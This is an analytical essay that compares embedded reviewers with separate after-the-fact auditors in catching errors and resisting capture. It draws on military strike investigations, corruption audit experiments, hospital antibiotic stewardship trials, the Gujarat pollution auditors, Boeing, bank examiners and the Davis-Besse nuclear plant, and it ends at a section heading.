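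The Israeli military can investigate quickly. It dismissed two officers within a week after its drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen on 1 April 2024. Most of those killed were foreigners, and several allied governments were demanding answers. The difficulty of investigating during a war therefore can't be the only reason for delays in other cases.

### Two inquiries without a public result

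American investigators began examining the strike on the school in Minab soon after it happened. By 5 March 2026, five days after the war began, Reuters was reporting that an initial inquiry pointed to American forces. The New York Times reported on 11 March that investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that the targeting data was outdated, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The military then opened a further investigation and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

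Three sources told CNN that the software used to develop targets carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the automatic check worked, but officials did not act on it.

In June President Trump said of the strike on an Iranian school, "I don't think it was us." In July more than two dozen senators demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation within a week. Iranian officials put the death toll at more than 175 children and teachers, which the senators said would make the strike the deadliest American attack on civilians since 1991. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of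 Iran school strike*).

By October the report had been nearly finished for months, but Hegseth's advisers told staff it would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Bloomberg, as relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Until it is released, outsiders can't judge how good the investigation was, and commanders elsewhere can't learn from it.

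The inspector general's evaluation of Southern Command's targeting, announced in May 2026, does not appear to have led to a published report by early December either. The strikes have continued, and one on 30 November killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026).

In May 2021 the same office completed an earlier, classified evaluation of whether the military's policies ensured that it struck only valid targets. In the redacted version, Khan reported, the office called the targeting process sound, although the military's own files contained many cases in which that process had failed. An auditor who checks that each step exists can miss that bad strikes still happen when the steps are followed as written.

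### Do audits deter?

The best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from studies of corruption. In the usual economic model of deterrence, an official steals if the gain, *b*, exceeds the expected penalty, *p* × *d* × *S*, where *p* is the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that the auditor detects the theft, and *S* the size of the penalty. Suppose the gain is 100, the penalty is 500, and auditors detect half of all thefts. With a 4 per cent chance of an audit, the expected penalty is only 10, so the official steals. Making the audit certain raises the expected penalty to 250, which is enough to deter the theft.

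Benjamin Olken tested almost exactly this change in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a randomised experiment covering more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages were told that government auditors would certainly examine their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4 per cent. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared the total with what the village claimed to have spent.

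In villages without the guaranteed audit, about 28 per cent of the spending was missing. Guaranteeing an audit cut this by about eight percentage points, or a little under a third. Much of the theft continued even when an audit was certain, perhaps because auditors mostly found procedural faults that would not support a prosecution. Officials in audited villages also adapted by giving more project jobs to their relatives, a form of favouritism that auditors were less likely to penalise.

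*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, compares Brazilian municipalities that had been audited before with others undergoing their first audit. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. The comparison was possible because the lottery could pick the same place more than once. Corruption was 8 per cent lower in the municipalities with an earlier audit, and the chance of later legal action was 20 per cent higher. Using a model, the economists estimate that most of the reduction came from officials' fear of legal and other consequences outside elections.

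Olken found a larger reduction than the Brazilian study did. His eight *percentage points* were almost a third of the theft, while the Brazilian figure is 8 *per cent* of the corruption. The treatments also differed, since Olken's officials knew that their current project would be audited, whereas the Brazilian officials had only been audited before.

Both studies are about people who knew they were doing wrong, but the Kabul strike team believed the car carried a bomb. Someone who expects the auditor to vindicate him has no reason to fear an audit, even if he knows it will happen.

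Audits could still make people more careful. Suppose watching a target for another ten minutes would cut the chance of a mistake from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If an audit were certain, and the penalty and detection rate were the same as before, the extra ten minutes would reduce the expected penalty by 0.05 × 0.5 × 500, or 12.5. The thief in the same position faced an expected penalty of 250. The threat of an audit therefore deters carelessness much less than theft, though many commanders will want to avoid killing civilians whether or not anyone checks.

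In the files Khan obtained, even that small incentive had almost disappeared. Investigators visited only one site across 1,311 cases, so they would have detected few mistakes, and none of the files recorded a penalty. Nobody has run a trial of audits on airstrikes, but given these numbers, the model predicts very little deterrence.

Raising the penalty would also have drawbacks. A Central Command spokesman told the Times that an honest mistake was not in itself a cause for discipline. There is a practical case for his view as well as a legal one, because people who expect punishment for errors may hide them or hold back from justified strikes. An analyst who captured strike footage told Khan that superiors who knew they had hit a bad target would often "tell the cameras to look somewhere else". They were adapting to what a reviewer could see, as the Indonesian officials did when they hired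 their relatives.

Audits probably help prevent honest mistakes more by informing people than by frightening them. By comparing hundreds of cases, reviewers could tell strike teams that families often shelter together in one house, or that a short scan of a building misses the people inside. But someone has to record the causes of mistakes and pass them on. Only a quarter of the accepted cases in Khan's files contained any further review, recommendation or lesson. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, tried to analyse the files together for a 2018 study that the military's leadership commissioned, but almost none of his findings appeared in its report.

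## Which placement catches more errors?

No published study appears to compare embedded lawyers, ethicists or red teams with separate auditors on the same decisions. The ethics consultation trials compared an ethicist with usual care, and the corruption studies compared more auditing with less. The closest evidence comes from hospital pharmacies and government purchasing, where researchers changed when or where a reviewer worked and measured the results.

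Work in these settings is more routine than in a targeting cell. A pharmacist sees hundreds of similar orders, and a laboratory result often shows within days who was right. The studies are therefore better evidence of how placement affects error detection than of how large the effect would be for airstrikes.

### Pharmacists on intensive care rounds

Leape and colleagues (1999), in *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events*, tested whether having a pharmacist present when intensive care doctors choose drugs reduces preventable harm from prescribing errors. At a teaching hospital in Boston, a senior pharmacist joined the rounds of one intensive care unit, stayed there for the morning and was on call for the rest of the day. The researchers compared this unit with a coronary care unit that had no such arrangement. They searched the records of randomly chosen patients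 from both units, before and after the change, for such harm.

In the pharmacist's unit, the rate of such harm fell by two-thirds, from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days. In the comparison unit, it rose from 10.9 to 12.4. Doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations. The fall in harm shows that many of these recommendations mattered. The acceptance rate alone would not show this, because the pharmacist could have raised only points the doctors would welcome.

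A later trial on general medicine wards in Detroit found 78 per cent less preventable drug harm when pharmacists joined the rounds, according to *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care* (2003). However, the ward with the pharmacist on rounds had two pharmacy staff and the comparison ward had one, so part of the benefit might have come from having an extra staff member, regardless of where that person worked.

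*A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors*, a three-phase study in a German surgical intensive care unit, comes closer to isolating the effect of location. Without a clinical pharmacist, 14 per cent of the drugs monitored involved a prescribing error. The rate fell to 5.1 per cent when a pharmacist reviewed patients' medication and to 3.3 per cent when the pharmacist also joined the ward rounds, so most of the improvement came from having a review at all.

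Even the smaller second step may not be due to the rounds. Errors were already falling during the review-only phase, from 348 in its first part to 274 in its second, which the researchers attribute to learning. If errors had kept falling at that rate for two more periods of the same length, the next phase would have had about 386 without any change in the pharmacist's role, compared with the 401 it actually had. Learning probably slows eventually, so the rounds may have helped, but the study can't show how much.

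Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues (2010), in *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, also found fewer prescribing errors and less related harm with a pharmacist on the ward. But the German researchers counted about ten times as many errors per patient-day as the Dutch team, which they suggest may be due to different definitions and counting methods. Comparing the number of errors two reviewers find in different places is therefore nearly meaningless.

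Being present may also help reviewers get the errors they find corrected. In a Taiwanese hospital, doctors accepted 65 per cent of pharmacists' written recommendations on antibiotics, and 89 per cent once the pharmacists made them in person on rounds, according to *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*. An auditor's report is also written advice, and it usually arrives much later.

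### Antibiotics: prior approval or later review

Hospitals try to limit unnecessary antibiotics because bacteria exposed to a drug can become resistant to it. Under prior approval, a doctor needs a specialist's permission before giving certain antibiotics. Under later review, the doctor prescribes freely, and after two or three days a specialist recommends continuing, changing or stopping the treatment. Although this review is after the fact, the patient is often still taking the drug and can benefit from the specialist's advice.

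The hospital's own staff usually do both kinds of review, so comparing the two shows the effect of timing while the reporting line stays roughly the same. These studies can't show what independence adds.

NEJM Journal Watch summarised a trial at Johns Hopkins Hospital that compared prior approval of antibiotic prescriptions with later review. Two medical teams worked under each method for four months, then swapped. Each arm had almost 2,700 patients, more than a quarter of whom received antibiotics. Infectious disease clinicians judged the prescriptions against guidelines.

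| Treated patients whose antibiotics broke the guidelines | Prior approval | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 34% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 41% | 36% |

Prior approval led to much better first choices of antibiotic, but by the third day, choices were slightly better under later review. An antibiotic that is right at first can be wrong two days later, once the laboratory has identified the infection, and the reviewer who approved it may never look again. Median antibiotic use was also lower under later review, at 6 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days compared with 8 under prior approval.

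Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*, studied 55,336 patients at the University of Pennsylvania in the two years before and after the hospital switched from prior approval to later review in June 2009. Before the switch, antibiotic use was falling by 9.75 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days each month. Afterward, it rose by 9.65 a month, and patients stayed in hospital longer.

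The two results may differ because the hospitals changed different things. When the Pennsylvania hospital dropped prior approval, doctors could prescribe many antibiotics without permission, but the hospital introduced later review for only three of them. The number of drugs under review therefore changed along with the timing. The study also had no comparison group, so anything else that changed around 2009 could have affected the trend. The Johns Hopkins trial had a better design but involved only four teams for eight months.

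Removing prior approval does not always sharply increase prescribing. In *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing*, Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues (2024) studied large hospitals in Alberta, Canada, that dropped prior approval in May 2022. Use of the previously restricted antibiotics rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. When pharmacists began reviewing prescriptions afterwards, they thought 9.8 per cent of patients needed a change.

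Waiting helps mainly because more information arrives. Anderson, Watson and colleagues planned to compare strict prior approval with later review at four North Carolina hospitals (*Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, 2019). The hospitals considered strict approval infeasible, largely because their leaders believed doctors would not accept it. For six months, pharmacists instead reviewed antimicrobial orders soon after the first dose, and for another six they reviewed them about 72 hours after the order. The sequence varied between hospitals.

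The pharmacists judged 20.4 per cent of antibiotics inappropriate in the early reviews and 41.0 per cent in the later ones. Results from cultures, the laboratory tests that identify bacteria, were available in 27.7 per cent of early reviews and 52.8 per cent of later ones. The pharmacists more often recommended changing the dose in early reviews, and more often recommended stopping or narrowing the treatment in later ones.

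Later review looked twice as good at finding errors but only slightly better at correcting them. Pharmacists recommended a change for 39 per cent of patients in the later reviews and 29 per cent in the early ones. Doctors were less willing to follow the later advice, adopting it at least partly in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 79 per cent for early advice. As a result, roughly 27 of every 100 patients reviewed had their treatment changed in the later reviews, compared with 23 in the early ones.

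In the surveys, 31 per cent of the doctors and other clinicians who answered also said they had chosen a different antibiotic at least once to avoid dealing with the pharmacist. Pharmacists also reviewed only 31 per cent of eligible patients. A commander's decision can likewise go unreviewed if the commander does not page the lawyer, whatever the reason.

Later review also seems to do little for decisions that nobody reviews. Engel-Dettmers, Al Naiemi and colleagues (2024) studied two Dutch urology wards in *Positive effects of audit and feedback on antimicrobial use in hospitalized patients*. Specialists changed the treatment of 67 of the 127 patients they reviewed, but antibiotic use on the wards as a whole did not change. Each case took about half an hour. The specialists gave advice by telephone, and the researchers note that an earlier study with face-to-face discussions found a wider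 effect.

The gains may not last either. *Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention* covers six months in which specialists at a large university hospital reviewed prescriptions for carbapenems, a class of powerful antibiotics, and discussed them at the bedside. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 11 per cent in the first month, then rose by 14.9 per cent.

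The newest large trials tested what an early check adds to existing later review. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) analysed the cancer patients in four trials that randomised whole hospitals, 59 in two of the trials and 92 in the other two. All the hospitals continued their routine reviews. In half of the trial arms, doctors who ordered a broad-spectrum antibiotic saw a computer prompt if the patient's estimated risk of a resistant infection was below 10 per cent. The prompt recommended a narrower drug, and doctors could override it for any reason.

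Use of broad-spectrum drugs in the first three days of the hospital stay fell by 17 to 27 per cent, with no sign that patients fared worse on transfers to intensive care or length of stay. The education and personal feedback that came with the prompts may explain part of the fall. The measure also favours an early check, because a specialist who arrives on day three can't change what the patient received on day one, though that is also a practical reason to check early.

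### The cost of holding up good decisions

In most of the hospital studies, researchers counted bad prescriptions but paid less attention to good ones that review delayed. Two other bodies of evidence show the harm that delay can cause.

In Punjab, Pakistan, officials who buy supplies for government offices need a separate accounting office to approve their purchases before it pays. This is outside review before the decision, and the reviewer can hold up a purchase. Oriana Bandiera and colleagues ran an experiment with 600 of these buyers and shifted some of the accounting office's authority to randomly chosen buyers. The buyers with more autonomy paid about 9 per cent less for comparable goods, with no loss of quality. The savings were larger where the accounting office tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year.

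The monitors existed to protect public money, and if they had prevented more waste than they caused, prices should have risen when they lost authority. In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, the researchers recommend giving buyers more freedom and auditing purchases rigorously afterwards. The experiment supports the first recommendation better than the second, because the researchers varied the buyers' freedom but not the later audits.

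American health insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment. A review of 25 studies associated this requirement with delayed care, preventable hospital admissions and lower rates of disease-free survival in cancer, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025). Johns Hopkins Medicine's *A Call for 'Radical Collaboration'* (2026) reports that even delays of one to three weeks in cancer care were associated with worse control of the disease, and that removing restrictions on psychiatric and addiction treatment was associated with less relapse and fewer emergency visits. Sicker patients may need more of the treatments that insurers restrict, so the approval requirement may not have caused all of this harm. Insurers also save money by refusing, which makes them more likely than a hospital pharmacist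 to reject appropriate treatment.

*What every intensivist must know about antimicrobial stewardship* cites pooled results in which restrictive measures, such as prior approval, and supportive ones, such as later review with feedback, each improved compliance with good practice by 15 per cent without harming patients overall. But it cautions against relying on restriction in intensive care, where patients need antibiotics without delay. Most hospitals seem to avoid relying on prior approval. In a survey of American paediatric programmes, *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, 5 per cent relied mainly on prior approval, 53 per cent on later review and 42 per cent on a mixture.

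### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 100 are flawed. An embedded reviewer sees 70 per cent of the flawed decisions and recognises 60 per cent of those as flawed, and the organisation always follows the advice. The reviewer stops 42 flawed decisions, and the other 58 go ahead. Thirty of those never reached the reviewer, and the reviewer missed the flaws in the other 28.

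Now suppose the organisation instead has a separate auditor who examines a random 10 per cent of decisions after the fact. With more time and better records, the auditor spots 80 per cent of the flaws in those decisions. The sample contains about ten flawed decisions, so the auditor finds about eight, all after the harm has occurred. The auditor judges each case better than the embedded reviewer does, but finds fewer than a fifth as many flaws because the sample is small.

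The auditor, however, can estimate the total number of flaws, which the embedded reviewer can't. Finding eight flaws in 100 randomly chosen decisions suggests about 80 in the full thousand, or 100 after allowing for those the auditor misses. The embedded reviewer's record lists 42 objections but not the other 58 flaws.

Suppose the organisation keeps the embedded reviewer and adds a second, who checks every decision the first let through before anyone acts on it. The second reviewer might spot 80 per cent of the 58 remaining flaws if the two have separate blind spots, but perhaps only 30 per cent if they share the same data, training and assumptions. Finally, suppose pressure leads the embedded reviewer to object to only 20 per cent of the flaws they see, instead of 60 per cent.

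| Flawed decisions stopped, out of 100 | Embedded reviewer spots 60% | Embedded reviewer under pressure, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded reviewer alone | 42 | 14 |
| With an added reviewer who shares the blind spots | 59 | 40 |
| With an added reviewer who has separate blind spots | 88 | 83 |

Pressure on the embedded reviewer removes two-thirds of the organisation's protection if that reviewer works alone, but only about a twentieth if a second reviewer who misses different errors backs them up. Even under pressure, the embedded reviewer stops more flawed decisions than the auditor finds.

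A small audit would probably not reveal the pressure, however. An auditor who sampled a tenth of the decisions that the embedded reviewer lets through would find about five flaws in a normal year and seven in a year of pressure, and chance could easily produce that difference. Meanwhile, the number of objections would fall from 42 to 14, which managers might welcome as a sign that decisions were improving.

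The comparison also depends on false alarms. Suppose the embedded reviewer also sees 70 per cent of the 900 sound decisions and wrongly objects to a tenth of those. That makes 63 false alarms alongside the 42 correct objections. Stopping all 105 decisions is worthwhile only if letting a flawed decision through does more than one and a half times as much harm as holding up a sound one.

Adding a reviewer who is just as likely to object would hold up another 84 sound decisions. If the new reviewer has separate blind spots, they would also catch 46 more flaws, so adding them would be justified only if a missed flaw did about 1.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the blind spots are shared, the new reviewer would catch only 17 more flaws, and a miss would have to do nearly five times as much harm.

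### Where blind spots come from

The chance that two reviewers both miss a flaw is the chance that one misses it multiplied by the chance that the other misses it *given that the first has*. If the reviewers share blind spots, this last figure is higher than the other reviewer's ordinary miss rate, though people often assume the two are equal. In the example, 12 of the 58 flaws would remain at the ordinary miss rate of 20 per cent, but 41 remain if shared blind spots raise the rate to 70 per cent.

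Reviewers who work from the same evidence are especially likely to make the same errors. A lawyer and a red-teamer who watch the same drone video will both miss a child who is out of the frame, even if they disagree about other things. Moving one of them to another agency would not help unless it also gave that person another source. In the Kabul case, CIA analysts apparently had seen signs of children that the strike team had not, but the warning came too late.

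A later reviewer can also have different blind spots from an earlier one, because more evidence may have arrived by then. The North Carolina pharmacists had the same employer and the same training in both kinds of review, yet they found twice as many inappropriate prescriptions when they waited, partly because they had more culture results. An organisation that can't wait can sometimes get the same advantage by paying for a separate source of evidence before it acts.

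The number of errors caught also depends on which decisions a reviewer sees. Of the 58 flaws in the example, 30 were in decisions that the embedded reviewer never saw. A second reviewer who also waits to be consulted might miss all 30, while a much less skilled one who reads the full list of decisions could catch some of them.

Pressure causes a different kind of miss, in which the reviewer may have spotted the flaw but kept quiet. In the example, pressure adds 28 misses that the embedded reviewer would normally have caught. A colleague with the same training and evidence but a different boss could report most of these. If that colleague caught 80 per cent of them and 30 per cent of the original 58, the two reviewers together would stop 54 flawed decisions instead of 40.

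### Matching the reviewer to the error

Only a review before the act can prevent a single irreversible mistake. The hospital results also support early review of first choices, since prior approval greatly reduced bad prescriptions on the first day.

A later reviewer is better placed to find patterns across cases because they can compare many of them. An embedded reviewer sees one decision at a time, often under pressure to move to the next, and may not remember, for example, that three similar military strikes went wrong the previous spring. Good records and time to read them would help an embedded reviewer notice such patterns.

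For errors of fact, the reviewer's sources matter more than whether the review is embedded or later. Later review has an advantage when the missing facts emerge with time, as culture results do, while an embedded reviewer has an advantage when nobody has written the facts down. A stewardship guideline reproduced by Guideline Central lists the extra clinical data as an advantage of later review and states that this should make prescribers more willing to take the advice. In North Carolina, the extra data did become available, but prescribers were no more willing to take the advice.

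Neither the timing nor the location of a review protects against a wrong standard. In most of these antibiotic studies, reviewers applied guidelines and researchers judged the results by guidelines too. If a guideline recommended the wrong drug, the early reviewer would approve it, the later reviewer would agree, and the researchers would record a success. The same could happen if a military's rules accepted too brief a scan for civilians. Finding such an error requires someone who knows the outcomes and is free to question the rule, and few auditors' mandates include that freedom.

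### When is it worth checking first?

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell studied a similar choice between preventing accidents through safety rules and making people pay for the harm afterwards. He identified four factors that decide which works better: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

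Making people pay for harm afterwards works well when they understand their own risks better than an official does. It is also cheap, because courts examine only the cases in which something went wrong, and they can examine those more closely. Rules that apply in advance work better when the harm exceeds what anyone could pay or when the victims are unlikely to sue, because the prospect of paying then gives people too little reason to be careful.

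Government purchasing in Punjab fits the case for checking later. The buyers know more about local prices than the monitor does, any loss is financial, and the invoices will still exist in a year. Airstrikes are closer to the opposite case. Nobody can compensate the dead, survivors rarely get a hearing, and the files from Iraq and Syria recorded no penalties. One of Shavell's factors counts against early review of strikes, since a lawyer usually knows less about the target than the analysts do. That is a reason both to doubt the lawyer's clearance and to give the lawyer better information.

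The worked example allows a rough test. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are flawed, *d* the share of flawed decisions the reviewer stops, *f* the share of sound decisions the reviewer wrongly holds, and *c* the average cost of reviewing a decision, including the delay to those the reviewer clears. With *M* and *F* again standing for the harm of a miss and of a false alarm, checking first is worthwhile when

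*p* × *d* × *M* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*.

In the example, this comes to 0.042 × *M* > *c* + 0.063 × *F*. Requiring approval for an antibiotic may not meet this condition if it prevents a few needless days of the drug but delays urgent treatment. Reviewing a strike on a family's house beforehand easily meets it if the target can be watched for another hour, but may not if the delay leaves soldiers under fire.

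Shavell's argument applies only partly to review. He was concerned with giving people the right incentives, which matter less for honest mistakes. He also compared rules with lawsuits, and an auditor who can only make recommendations imposes much less than a court does.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount. Regulators know too little, and some of those who cause harm never pay for it in full, so using both is generally better. The antibiotic trials also suggest this, since prompts at the moment of ordering improved prescribing in hospitals that already had later review. An organisation with both kinds of review can also use each to correct the other. If audits keep finding the same flaw in decisions that the embedded reviewer cleared, the reviewer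 should start looking for it. If audits find almost no flaws in a whole class of decisions, the organisation can stop delaying those decisions for embedded review.

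## Which placement resists capture?

Combining embedded and later review achieves little if both reviewers have stopped reporting what they find. At least five things can cause a reviewer to stop, and changing the reviewer's placement tends to remove one cause and leave others.

| Route to capture | How it works | Placement most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Control of careers | The people under review rate, promote or reassign the reviewer | Embedded reviewers employed by the organisation |
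| Payment by the reviewed | The client can take its business to a more lenient firm | Separate audit by a private firm |
| Familiarity | After long contact, the reviewer comes to see things as the staff do | Embedded and resident reviewers, and auditors who keep returning |
| Dependence for information | The reviewer needs the goodwill of the people who hold the facts | Anyone without a legal right of access, including most red teams |
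| Removal or defunding from above | Leaders dismiss the reviewer, cut the budget or leave the post empty | Any reviewer whom the organisation's leaders appoint or fund |

Researchers have tested the effect of payment in a randomised experiment and of familiarity in a large statistical study. Evidence on the other three routes to capture comes mostly from case histories, which can show that a route exists but not how common it is.

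### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator. The rules were meant to keep the auditors honest. The regulator recertified them every two years, could ban any who filed false reports, and let a firm audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

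But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

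In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At the plants that still hired their own auditors, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

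Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report false compliance, which brought the rate down to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and their reports were more truthful at the plants that did not pay them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, emissions at the plants in the new scheme were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most. They had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits probably would have changed much less if the regulator had usually ignored them.

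The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements, and back-checks achieve little if auditors still win business by being known as lenient. Some false reporting continued under the new scheme, with 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings falling just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

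The Gujarat auditors worked for separate firms, faced a ban for cheating and had to rotate, but these rules gave little protection until someone other than the companies they audited chose and paid them. A private auditor's independence therefore depends more on who can take the work away than on whether the auditor works for a separate firm. The whole scheme is harder to copy where nobody can repeat the measurement. An engineer can sample a chimney again ten days later, but someone reviewing an airstrike cannot observe the house as it was before the strike.

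### Auditors who come back

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites this case as a reason to study what auditors fail to report. The study analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits in 66 countries, all by one large company that checks working conditions for international brands.

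In comparisons of audits of the same factory over time, teams reported 4 per cent fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before, or about 6.2 violations instead of the average 6.5. They reported 8 per cent fewer when the factory or its agent, instead of the brand, paid for the audit.

Both effects were small, and the effect of familiarity was about half that of payment. Unlike the Gujarat team, Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could count only the violations that auditors reported. A returning auditor may have overlooked real violations or stopped citing trivial ones. The researchers did account for the tendency of later audits to find fewer problems, whoever conducts them.

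Although experience of a particular factory reduced the number of violations reported, teams with a longer-serving auditor reported more, with the increase tapering off as length of service grew. Teams with more training in auditing also reported more violations. An organisation can therefore keep veteran reviewers and move them between sites.

Rotation can slow reviews down. Managers at several auditing firms told the researchers that sending the same person back could save time, because that person already knew the site and its staff. Losing that familiarity probably matters more in a military operations room, since Dickinson's interviews suggest that lawyers need close contact with a unit to influence it.

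### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were called authorised representatives. They were embedded reviewers with an unusual conflict of interest, because they acted for the FAA but worked for Boeing.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, blames faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture.

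The committee also published results from Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about what would happen if they reported it. Those who felt pressure did not necessarily give in to it, and employees with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But if more than a quarter of reviewers are afraid to report pressure, a company that relies on formal complaints will underestimate the problem.

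In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the company did not make adequate design changes, according to Business Jet Traveler. Because the representative had already noticed the problem, a rule requiring representatives to send such concerns directly to the regulator might have helped more than better technical training.

Even so, reaching the regulator would not have guaranteed action. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing could not dismiss the FAA's experts, but it could appeal to their managers, who could overrule them.

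Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Transportation Committee replied that the regulatory system needed repair if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

### Examiners with desks inside the banks

Resident reviewers work among the people they review but have an outside employer, the reverse of the Boeing arrangement. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised large banks partly this way, with some of its examiners working from offices inside them. In 2009, after the financial crisis, it commissioned David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more.

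According to Bloomberg News, Beim found that examiners inside the banks needed the bankers' cooperation and often thought "a non-confrontational style" would help them get it. Examiners who depend on bankers for information, such as an explanation of a complicated trade, have a reason not to annoy them, even if they aren't friends.

The examiners' own managers made matters worse. According to Beim's account, as reported by Common Dreams (2014), they made decisions by consensus and watered down findings through layers of vetting, and examiners feared contradicting their superiors. One supervisor described the experience as "regulatory capture". CU Times (2014) reported that examiners also told Beim how much they needed senior support when a bank complained about them, and how demoralising it was to go without it.

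Beim's evidence consists largely of interviews conducted after a disaster, and the interviewees may have blamed the culture for things that nobody foresaw. But the banks had no formal control over the examiners' careers, so having an outside employer was not enough to prevent capture. If the outside employer dislikes conflict, its staff can advance by avoiding it, just as they might if the bank employed them.

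### Nuclear inspectors and Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors are better protected from capture than most reviewers. The NRC controls their careers, and the seven-year limit and the rules on socialising reduce familiarity. Inspectors also have a legal right of access, which makes them less dependent on the plant's goodwill. Power companies pay most of the NRC's costs through fees, but the fees are compulsory and a plant can't choose its inspector, so the arrangement resembles Gujarat's central pool.

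In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout the years that the acid was leaking.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the corrosion. Inspectors knew about several symptoms, including acid deposits and filters that kept clogging with rust, but did not understand how serious they were. This looks more like a lack of knowledge than capture. Inspectors from another agency with the same training would probably have missed the corrosion too.

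The inspectors were also misinformed. The plant's operator later admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC about the reactor's condition, and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million. A right of access helps inspectors only if they know what to ask for or if the records are accurate.

Capture is a more plausible explanation for what happened at NRC headquarters. In late 2001, NRC staff were worried about cracks in reactors of this type and drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. Senior officials instead let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that they did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown, although the agency's chairman disputed the finding. The rules that protected the resident inspectors did not apply to the officials who decided whether to act.

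### Commanders who grade their lawyers

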